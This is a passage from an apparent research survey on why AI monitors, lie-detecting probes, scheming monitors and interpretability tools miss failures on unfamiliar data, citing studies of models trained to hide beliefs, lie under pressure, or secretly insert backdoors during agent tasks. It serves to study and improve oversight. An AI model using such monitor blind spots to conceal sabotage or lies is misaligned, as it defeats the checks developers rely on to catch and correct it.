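In a separate test, Guan and colleagues placed hovering cubes on both sides of the boundary in the same 40 scenes. The judge accepted 0 of 160 above the rim and 148 of 160 below it. Acceptance below the rim depended on the camera position. The judge accepted none of those cubes from directly overhead, but all 160 from an oblique angle.

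The researchers designed this test because their original one had missed the problem. In the original test set for this judge, task and camera, all the hovers were above the rim. The judge accepted none of the failures in that set, so the researchers recorded that the judge had no blind spot. When they later used its verdicts to select training data, hovers made up 81% of the failures it accepted. The single category "hover" contained one group of failures that the judge could detect and another that it usually could not.

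### How far the robot result generalises

In the refit-only control, refitting the distribution to every attempt raised the miss rate by 10.3 points but left the success rate almost unchanged. Selecting only successful attempts added another 8.6 points (interval 1.4 to 15.8), so more than half of the total increase came from refitting alone.

One reason is that the fitted distribution favours lower heights, whereas the untrained robot drew heights evenly between 4 and 50 mm. The researchers calculate that this change in the distribution's shape alone would raise the share of heights below 20 mm from 34.8% to 41.5%.

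The script probably contributed too. It used the same distribution of heights whether or not the gripper would let go, so learning to release the cube lower could also lower the hovers. The fitting procedure also capped the chance of release at 98%, so some hovers remained however well the robot learned. A robot with separate settings for releasing and holding might not show the effect. Guan and colleagues tried a neural-network policy on a stacking task, but they trained it only once, and just 3 of its 132 failures were hovers, too few to test the idea.

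The main result also comes from a simulation with one judge, one task and one camera. The researchers revised the experiment after seeing earlier results and reused some random seeds, so it was not an independent confirmation. The simulation shows convincingly that a monitor can catch a smaller share of failures as an agent improves, even if the agent doesn't try to deceive it, but not how often this happens.

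Language models show a parallel. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers. On mathematics problems that every model got wrong at least once, one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones tended to carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent solution.

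By these figures, the judge missed 32% of the weaker model's errors and 83% of the stronger model's. The stronger model would have to be wrong less than 39% as often as the weaker one for fewer of its errors to get past this judge. Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than one model before and after training, but a change of version could have a similar effect. The judge and the stronger model also come from the same family, though the pattern was similar for nearly all the judges.

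Missed failures can become more common in absolute terms if the agent trains on the judge's scores. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open a particular drawer, using scores from a vision model as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 points, but attempts that opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. On the robot's attempts before this training, the vision model had separated successes from all failures with an AUROC of 0.850, but successes from wrong-drawer failures with an AUROC of only 0.539, which is close to guessing. The overall figure was higher because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise.

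Training on a judge's verdicts does not always have this result. Guan and colleagues used two judges to select training data in several settings. In six of the seven cases where they had found a blind spot beforehand, the failure rate in the blind spot still fell, though usually by less than when the simulator selected the data. In the seventh, it rose by 7.8 points.

Sometimes the agent writes its own monitor. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, had AI agents write programs for games and other tasks, along with checks to report problems. The agents revised their programs over many rounds, keeping a version only if it did the task better, so nothing rewarded them for better checks. The researchers then changed the environments enough to make some programs fail. The checks that the coding agent Codex wrote missed 52% to 89% of these failures in four of the five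 types of task, but caught all eight in the fifth.

More training did not make the checks worse, and for one task the miss rate fell from 95% to 64% over three generations of programs. The agents could also do much better when they knew what the checks were for. In one game, the miss rate for new programs fell from 69% to 6% when the researchers told Codex that only a failed check would call it back. Poor coverage in this case resulted largely from what the agents had been asked to improve.

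### Why both miss rates matter

The number of missed failures per run shows how much harm currently gets through. In the tray experiment, missed hovers fell by a factor of almost six after training, although the conditional miss rate alone would suggest that training had made matters worse. But the number of missed failures can look reassuring just because failures have become rare. If a worn gripper brought hovers back to 15.9% of attempts and the judge still missed half of them, about 8% of attempts would end in a missed hover, compared with 5% before training.

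An out-of-date miss rate also distorts estimates of how often the agent fails. In 10,000 attempts by the trained robot, the judge rejected 89 hovers and accepted 86, a total of 175. An operator who inspected only the rejected attempts would find 89 hovers, and correcting for missed cases with the untrained robot's 31% miss rate would give an estimate of 129, about a quarter too low.

Keeping the estimated miss rate up to date takes more attempts as the agent improves. The untrained robot would produce 175 hovers in about 1,100 attempts, while the trained one needed 10,000. Deliberately constructed cases, like the cubes on either side of the tray rim, require far fewer attempts, but the developer has to know which boundary to test.

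## Explanations fitted to visited states

An explanation is easier to check in new states than a monitor is, because a developer can run the agent and see whether the explanation was right. The hard part is choosing and producing those states.

### Decision trees that imitate a policy

DAgger, an algorithm by Ross and colleagues, collects training data in rounds to include the states that a surrogate's own mistakes lead to. The expert chooses the actions in the first round. In later rounds, the surrogate chooses them, or the two are mixed, with the expert's share shrinking over time. In every round, the expert labels each visited state with the action it would have taken, and the surrogate trains again on all the data so far.

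VIPER, the tree-fitting method of Bastani and colleagues, applies the same rounds to decision trees, with the latest tree acting alone after the first round. Before it fits each new tree, it draws a sample from all the data so far, giving each state a chance of selection in proportion to what a mistake there could cost. After the last round, the developer keeps the tree that does best in cross-validation. The cost of a mistake is

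$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the reward the network can expect if it carries on as usual, and the second term is what it can expect after the worst possible action. If the network always takes the action it rates highest, this is the same quantity that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. A state where every action leads to about the same reward gets almost no weight.

Bastani and colleagues justify the weights with an artificial example. One policy chooses a different action from the expert in only about one step per run and earns no reward, while another does so in a constant share of steps and earns almost the maximum. A small tree should therefore use its branches where mistakes lose the most reward. Their trees of under 1,000 nodes played a version of Pong perfectly and were about a tenth the size of DAgger's.

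That helps if the tree has to play well, but a person who reads the tree as an explanation also needs it to be right in states where a wrong action matters little. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that methods like VIPER sacrifice fidelity for reward. On one task in the strategy game StarCraft II, VIPER's explanations succeeded only about 40% of the time, though this reflects the difficulty of the task rather than unfamiliar states. Their alternative subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the surrogate's action probabilities differ from the agent's. Unfamiliar states raise a further problem because VIPER's weights depend on the network's own estimates of reward. If the network wrongly rates a rare state as harmless, VIPER gives that state little weight.

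More rounds do not necessarily broaden the data either, because VIPER's later rounds collect the states that the tree visits. Suppose a developer applies VIPER to the Frozen T-Maze agent that remembers the colour signal, and the first tree uses only location after the first step. When that tree acts, it follows the same two paths as the agent. Later rounds then add more copies of states already in the data, and reweighting cannot add a missing state, so the tree's error on the ice would remain after every round.

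This conclusion is inferred from how the algorithm works, not measured. Because the network can label any state it receives, a developer could remedy the gap by running the tree in the icy maze and getting correct labels there, but would first have to think of ice and have a way to simulate it.

Bastani and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by replacing the network with the tree, so differences between the two no longer matter. The tree is also simple enough for a program to check its behaviour in unvisited states. For a toy version of Pong, they tried to prove that the tree never loses when play starts anywhere in the upper half of the screen, within set limits on the ball's speed. The checker found a starting state from which the tree loses, and making the paddle slightly longer fixed this. Such a proof requires exact equations for how the environment behaves, which they did not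 have for the Atari game. It also covers only the tree, so it offers no guarantee if the network still controls the agent.

### Networks with fewer dimensions

Other explanations simplify part of the network itself. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simplified network still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers to predict closing brackets, using 200,000 strings of nested brackets. The strings had 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting.

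To do this, the network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. It uses attention, in which each position produces a "query" vector and a "key" vector. The more closely a query matches the key of an earlier position, the more information the network takes from that position. The researchers recorded keys and queries for 1,000 training strings, found the few directions along which they varied most, and discarded the rest. They then ran the network with these reduced vectors.

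Reduced to four dimensions, the network matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing. On strings with unfamiliar patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfectly accurate. Replacing each key and query with the nearest of a few typical ones produced a similar gap.

The cause seems to be that the strongest directions carry coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, which is usually enough in a familiar pattern. The finer distinctions needed elsewhere account for less of the variation, so the reduction removes them first. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original network was right about 75% of the time. A version reduced to eight dimensions did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original still performed adequately. Anyone who studied the reduced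 network would conclude that the original had learned a cruder rule than it had.

Another simplification, which made each position attend only to its best match, erred in the opposite direction. It agreed closely with the original network except on deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. At those depths the original spreads some attention to other brackets even when its best match is correct, and the simplification removes that fault. This error is more dangerous for oversight, because a reader would expect the real network to handle deep nesting better than it does. It also shows that a simplification can have a coverage gap without being fitted to any data, since this one uses none.

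Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with larger networks trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. They simplified one attention head (a single unit of the attention mechanism) at a time. On characters that the original network predicted correctly, the simplified versions matched it more often in Java than in JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was small for spaces and keywords and largest for names that had appeared earlier in the function. When they simplified one head that copies such names, agreement was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in an unseen language. Deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

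Fitting the simplification to more varied data might close some of these gaps. The researchers doubt it would close all of them, because a feature can matter greatly in rare cases yet account for little of the variation in a large sample. Their networks were small, and they simplified only one component at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists the fidelity of such simplifications as an open problem.

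### Circuits on their worst inputs

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that, according to the researchers who identified it, performs a particular task. Researchers usually judge a circuit by how well it reproduces the full model's output on average. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked at the worst cases for three published circuits:

- The indirect-object circuit, in the language model GPT-2 Small, completes sentences such as "Afterwards, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a necklace to" with the right name.
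- The greater-than circuit, in the same model, completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a number above 41.
- The docstring circuit, in a small four-layer model, fills in the next parameter name in the description of a Python function.

To isolate a circuit, they ran the model on the real input but replaced every contribution from outside the circuit with the corresponding one from a second, "corrupted" input. They then compared the full model's output probabilities $M$ with the circuit's, $C$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

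$$D(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_x M(x)\,\log\frac{M(x)}{C(x)}$$

The sum runs over every token $x$ in the vocabulary, and the result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical. They combined 1,000 real inputs with 1,000 corrupted ones, giving a million pairs for each circuit:

| Divergence | Indirect object | Docstring | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| 99th percentile | 9.25 | 8.03 | 4.23 |
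| Maximum | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |

If the model is certain of its answer and the logarithm is natural, a divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 0.6%, and a divergence of 14.64 means a probability of less than one in a million.

Even the averages are poor, but the test was harsher than usual. In the original data for the indirect-object task, the real and corrupted inputs differed only in the names, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also let the place and the object differ, so the replaced components carried more conflicting information. The spread within each column is therefore better evidence than the averages.

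The indirect-object circuit often failed when the gift was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that components outside the circuit become active in those sentences. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted input, which had a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" as its answer. The greater-than circuit did much better. Its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases, and it diverged most on late years such as 94, where few answers are possible.

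These inputs all belong to the task and follow the same templates that researchers use to study the circuits. The coverage gap here is within familiar data, but an average hides it. The list of gifts had only eight entries, and different gifts or rewritten sentences could well reveal more failures.

The researchers also calculated that with 1,049 independent samples, the sample's 99.5th percentile is an upper limit on the true 99th percentile, with 95% confidence. The worst 1% of inputs can still be arbitrarily bad. Because their million pairs reuse the same 2,000 inputs, they suggest counting the pairs as only 1,000 independent samples.

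### Sparse autoencoders on new kinds of text

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a network's activations into features that people can try to interpret. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a long list $z$ of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction per active feature:

$$\hat h = W z + b$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions and $b$ is a constant vector. Developers train the SAE on activations from a large body of text so that $\hat h$ stays close to $h$. A transcoder works the same way but predicts a layer's output from its input.

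The most direct evidence on how these tools cope with new data comes from Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. They trained SAEs and transcoders on general text for two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. They then applied them to web text from after the models' training, to company financial filings, and to prompts designed to make a model state falsehoods. For each kind of text, they found the 64 directions that carry most of the activation and measured their distance from the dictionary's own 64 strongest directions. The table converts those distances into overlaps, where 100% means that the two sets span the same space:

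| Text | GPT-2 transcoder | GPT-2 SAE | Pythia transcoder | Pythia SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training text | 73% | 26% | 53% | 23% |
| Later web text | 70% | 26% | 41% | 19% |
| Financial filings | 25% | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Prompts that invite falsehoods | 22% | 6% | 15% | 5% |

Two random sets of 64 directions would overlap by about 8% in GPT-2 and 3% in Pythia, so on the filings and the misleading prompts, the SAEs' strongest directions matched the models' own only slightly better than chance, or no better. Later web text made much less difference.

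This may be less serious in practice than it looks. When Lim and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into the two models, the prediction loss changed by less than 0.05 in every case. Each GPT-2 dictionary has 24,576 features, so it can probably reconstruct directions that are not among its 64 strongest.

Good reconstruction is weak evidence for an explanation, however. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a short proof for a linear autoencoder whose feature directions are at right angles. If $Q$ is any rotation, the dictionary $W' = WQ$ gives exactly the same reconstructions, because

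$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

The feature strengths do change, to $z' = Q^\top z$. Suppose one feature responds only to legal text and another only to French. After a 45-degree rotation, each responds to both legal text and French. A probe that uses both features loses no information, but a person who looks at one feature at a time can no longer tell what it stands for. Real training does not necessarily cause such a rotation, but if it did, a reconstruction score would not reveal it.

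This also limits what the more encouraging results can show. *SAEPO* (2026) applied an SAE trained on web text to a small Qwen model's own work on mathematics and code. The reconstructions pointed in nearly the same direction as the real activations, with cosine similarities of 0.957 and 0.952 (1 is perfect). After further training of the model, 94 to 97% of the 1,000 most active features were still among the most active. These results are good evidence that the tool still works broadly as before, but weaker evidence about rare features, which by definition are not among the most active.

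Lim and colleagues also tested the features more directly by removing the 32 that mattered most for a prediction. They divided the resulting fall in the predicted token's score by the fall from removing all features, so a higher ratio means that the chosen features drive more of the prediction. The ratio was 0.74 for the GPT-2 transcoder on misleading prompts. They then rotated the dictionary towards the new text's main directions and refitted it to about 2,000 unlabelled activations, which took half a second and raised the ratio to 0.96. A similar repair of an SAE on the larger Llama-3.1-8B raised the ratio only from 0.789 to 0.794.

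These scores come from the new text alone, so they measure how much a repair helps but not how much the shift had lowered the scores. Another result in the paper suggests that the overlap is a poor guide to the quality of an explanation. Rotation without refitting raised the overlap to 100%, but the removal test result fell from 0.74 to 0.44.

Retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on new text requires samples of that text, so it can't help with states that nobody has recorded. It may also have side effects. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) found that an SAE retrained on a new domain largely lost its ability to reconstruct general text. The paper instead trains a second SAE on what the original fails to reconstruct and adds the two outputs together.

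The information an SAE discards can matter more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests to a Gemma model. A probe that read SAE reconstructions instead of the real activations scored 0.0018 lower on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.048 lower on new datasets and jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data only reduced the second drop to 0.039. The prompts were new to the probe but not necessarily unlike the SAE's own training text, so the comparison doesn't measure the SAE's coverage gap directly. As in the result with brackets, the discarded information made almost no difference until the inputs changed.

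Some comparisons are more favourable to SAEs. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that SAE features classified unfamiliar images better than the vision models' original representations did. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. Features that worked well on one dataset transferred unevenly to others, but so did ordinary probes. When a feature does not activate on an unfamiliar input, the concept may still be present. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns that a feature can produce few false positives on new inputs and still detect only part of the concept it appears to represent.

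### Language models' explanations of themselves

Language models can also explain their own answers. The model writes each explanation for the case at hand, without fitting it to a log, so it can give one in any state it reaches, though the explanation may be inaccurate.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, for example whether a patient described in a short profile has heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted how the first would answer a slightly different question, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement:

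$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is one third, because a third of the errors are gone. Over 7,000 pairs of questions and five predicting models, the gain was between 11% and 37%, depending on which model was explaining itself. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that a model's explanations of its own answers contain some self-knowledge.

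In roughly 5 to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, for example, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve despite that principle. In an income-prediction task, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead when the altered question changed the person's education, but no more likely when it changed their sex or race. The explanations seem least reliable about some of the features that matter most to the answer.

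Each altered question differed from the original in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol level. The researchers drew the altered questions from the same real datasets as the originals to keep them plausible. They report the same conclusions for other limits on the difference, but the data still consist of ordinary cases. Each test also concerns a single answer, whereas an agent's early actions can change the states it faces later.

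Keeping the questions close made sense because even a faithful explanation of a model's reasoning may be of little use for predicting what the model will do in a state far from the one explained. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example in which a model decides that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs more. That explanation is faithful, but it doesn't help anyone predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, which depends on what the model believes a bill weighs.

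## Probes and text monitors used on data unlike their training data

To train or test a monitor, developers need examples in which they know whether the behaviour occurred. They seldom have such examples of serious misconduct by a language model in real use, so they train on substitutes, such as lies that a prompt asked for or conversations that another model wrote. The monitor's performance in deployment depends on what it learned from these substitutes.

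### What a probe learns from its labels

A probe reads one vector of activations, $x_j$, for each token $j$ of a text and combines these vectors into a single score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j\, w^\top x_j\Big)$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The factor $\alpha_j$ sets how much each token counts. In the simplest linear probe, every token counts equally, so $\alpha_j = 1/n$. An attention probe also learns a vector $q$ and gives more weight to tokens that match it:

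$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q^\top x_j)}{\sum_k \exp(q^\top x_k)}$$

Training adjusts these numbers until $p$ is close to 1 for examples labelled "harmful" and close to 0 for the rest. It can use any difference between the two groups to do this, including topic, format or length. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, when they asked GPT-4o to write high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. The first conversations relied too much on particular words. The researchers changed how they generated the text, then used a classifier that only counts words to find and remove examples whose labels it could predict from such words.

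Labels that cover too much text can cause the same problem. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained probes on long agent sessions, some of which contained requests for help with cyberattacks. One probe learned from a label for each passage and another from a single label for the whole session. The percentages below are average detection rates across false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%, converted from the paper's rescaled score (partial AUROC). The probe with passage labels caught 81% of harmful requests, and the one with session labels caught 32%. The probe with session labels was slightly better at identifying harmful sessions (92% against 90%). It had probably learned the general features of harmful sessions, which are little help in finding the harmful part.

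### Substitutes for rare misconduct

*Testing few-shot coup probes*, a short write-up of an experiment, explains that real examples of an AI system planning to escape are scarce because a developer who had many of them would probably stop using that system. *Coup probes*, an earlier proposal, suggested training probes for catastrophic actions on off-policy text instead. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2026) compares four kinds of training text: text in which the model shows the behaviour naturally, in a situation that rewards it, or because a prompt asks for it, and text from another source.

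To label a statement as a lie, developers also need to know what the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define a lie in *Did you lie?* as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned the answer as a reflex. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, looked at seven families of models that other groups had trained to hide something. They found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. When a lie detector fails on such a model, the reason may be that the model's statements were wrongly labelled as lies.

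### Short training prompts and very long inputs

Input length is one simple way that data can differ from training data, and it drastically affected Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini. Kramár and colleagues left very long inputs out of the training data for most of their probes. To test the probes on long inputs, they surrounded requests with code from public repositories. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and they built the harmful ones similarly.

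| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all tokens equal | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe using only the highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
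| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reading the text | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The formulas above explain the first two rows. Suppose 100 tokens of an input are harmful and an attention probe gives each of them 1,000 times the weight of any other token. In an input of 10,000 tokens, the harmful ones receive 91% of the total weight. In an input of a million tokens, they receive only 9%, and a linear probe would give them 0.01%. The probe may respond to the harmful tokens as strongly as before, but its output now depends mostly on the other tokens.

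A probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but a longer input gives harmless tokens more chances to score highly by accident, so false alarms rise. As a compromise, the team's preferred design computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models write and improve programs, produced another design that did about as well.

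Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations from million-token inputs do not fit in the accelerators' memory. The new designs achieved most of the benefit without that cost. The researchers could develop them because they knew that length was the problem and could work out why it caused misses.

The preferred probe also missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included some, and 42% of requests that another model had disguised. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. No monitor was best on every kind of test. Kramár and colleagues got a slightly lower overall error by sending Flash the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, although the error bars were wide.

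The team's main measure is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. On this measure, the plain attention probe had an error of 3.5% and the preferred probe 2.6%. The plain attention probe missed almost nine in ten of the long attacks, which a reader could not tell from those two figures.

### Synthetic training data that transferred

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on activations from Llama 3.3 70B to recognise high-stakes interactions, in which the model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The training data were synthetic conversations generated by GPT-4o. The researchers tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical records, mental health discussions and conversations with tool calls. The attention probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development portions of four of these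 datasets, with no training on them.

That is good transfer, but not good enough for a probe to be the only monitor. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases in the test sets, compared with 55% for the best language model that read the text. The test may also have been easier than real use, because GPT-4o labelled the outside data as well and the researchers discarded cases that it classed as ambiguous. When they labelled some of the remaining cases by hand, their labels mostly matched GPT-4o's.

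Text monitors can learn from synthetic data too. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors for detecting scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the developers' own. Each monitor was a language model prompted to rate how suspicious an agent's transcript was, from 1 to 10. The transcript included messages, tool calls and results, but not the agent's private reasoning.

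The researchers generated 2,000 synthetic traces in two ways. Either a single model wrote the whole transcript, or one model played the agent and another made up the tools' responses. They tried 15 prompts with three monitor models and kept the combination that did best on each synthetic set. They then tested these combinations on 7,500 runs in which agents worked in real software sandboxes. In half of these runs, the agent had a secret second task, such as adding a backdoor while it set up cloud storage.

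Averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 20%, the monitor chosen on the first synthetic set caught 86.6% of the sabotage and the one chosen on the second caught 85.3%. Guessing would catch 10%. More elaborate tuning on the synthetic traces rarely helped and sometimes hurt, because the prompts began to fit quirks of the synthetic text. A monitor tuned on 1,000 traces from the sandboxes reached only 81%, so using synthetic data probably caused few of the monitors' remaining errors.

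These cases were fairly blatant, however. The agents were following instructions to do something plainly harmful, and the researchers dropped the 49% of instructed runs in which the agent did not complete the secret task. They removed the instruction from the transcript, but an agent with its own goals might conceal its actions more carefully.

Alfano and colleagues tested a similar transfer with their cyber-misuse probes, which read the activations of Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. They had automatically generated a large set of agent sessions, some with tool responses invented by a language model and others with tools that really ran. On sessions with real tools, a probe trained on invented responses had a partial AUROC of 0.892, against 0.903 for one trained with real tools (0.5 is guessing). Converted as before, these scores correspond to catching 79% and 82% of harmful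 passages. The difference could be due to chance.

On test sessions from Beam, a probe trained on sessions by another model, DeepSeek V4.1, scored 0.897, somewhat lower than the 0.926 scored by a probe trained on Beam's own sessions. Both probes read Beam's activations, so only the origin of the training text differed.

The loss was much greater outside the automated campaign. A probe trained only on the campaign's sessions scored 0.937 on new sessions from the same campaign, but 0.698 on sessions from deployment and outside vendors. The share of harmful passages it caught fell from 88% to 43%. A training set of about the same size that mixed all the sources raised the outside score to 0.836, with 69% of harmful passages caught, and lowered the campaign score only to 0.930. The loss therefore came mostly from the campaign's lack of variety compared with the other sources, and invented tool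 responses did little harm by themselves.

### Deception probes and other kinds of lie

Many deception probes follow a recipe that the AI safety organisation Apollo Research used. The developer takes true statements and presents each one twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The probe learns to distinguish from the activations which instruction came before the statement. The developer leaves out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe cannot use the truth of the finished sentence.

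Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained such a probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten sets of the model's own honest and deceptive replies. The mean AUROC was 0.689. It was 0.984 on one set in which the model tried to convince someone of a falsehood, but only 0.374 on questions where the model knew the answer and was under pressure to lie. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. It answered truthfully about known software problems, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

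Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors that work on prompted lies also work on lies that come from training. They first built a set of about 5,000 replies to trivia questions, using 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. They then fine-tuned two Qwen models to produce 13 models that each conceal something. One treats the user as a woman, using feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

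The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's recipe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The researchers retrained every detector on each fine-tuned model, so the detectors were not simply out of date. They also used prompts to produce the hidden-gender behaviour in models that had not been fine-tuned. The first and third detectors were close to guessing on these models too, so they had trouble with this kind of lie whether it came from prompting or fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted models, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the fine-tuned ones.

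Some of the loss came from the alarm threshold. The AUROC of Apollo's recipe fell less sharply, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still tended to rank lies above honest replies. Cooney and colleagues also found a fault in the threshold code released with the original Apollo probe. Its developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate, but the corrected figure is 73.2%.

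A language model that read the fine-tuned models' private reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only runs in which the hidden belief was visible in that reasoning, which gave this monitor an advantage.

### Role-play and obedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found out more about what deception probes detect. They had three language models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 replies from the characters and from the ordinary assistant. They count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant would normally say. This definition is open to dispute, since a model in character may not "believe" the assistant's answer at that moment. The researchers chose it because users see the same false claim either way.

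In the first test, each false reply followed the character's prompt and each true reply followed the ordinary assistant's prompt. A probe could therefore score perfectly just by recognising the prompt. In the second test, both replies followed the character's prompt. A third test set truth against obedience. For example, the model had to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probe compared "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

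| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after "be honest" or "be dishonest" (Apollo's recipe) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be truthful | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
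| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus questions where the prompt demands a false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the probes did well in the first column, but two of them fell below chance when the prompt no longer revealed the answer. In the last column, every probe except the researchers' own tended to rate a false answer that followed instructions as more honest than a true answer that went against them. This could also explain the Boeing example, where the model's honest answer went against its instructions.

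The researchers' own probe, in the last row, differs from the one above it mainly in its training data. They added yes-or-no questions with a prompt telling the model to always give the wrong answer. In these examples the false answer both follows the instruction and is more likely, so the probe cannot use obedience or likelihood as a stand-in for truth.

Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training data with that confusion in mind. The result with the characters is stronger evidence, because the training data contained no characters. But removing the known confusions may not be enough. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests, yet its AUROC was only 0.171 when both replies followed the character's prompt. Something else must have caused the low score, and the researchers have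 not identified it.

### Targeted probes, selected directions and causal features

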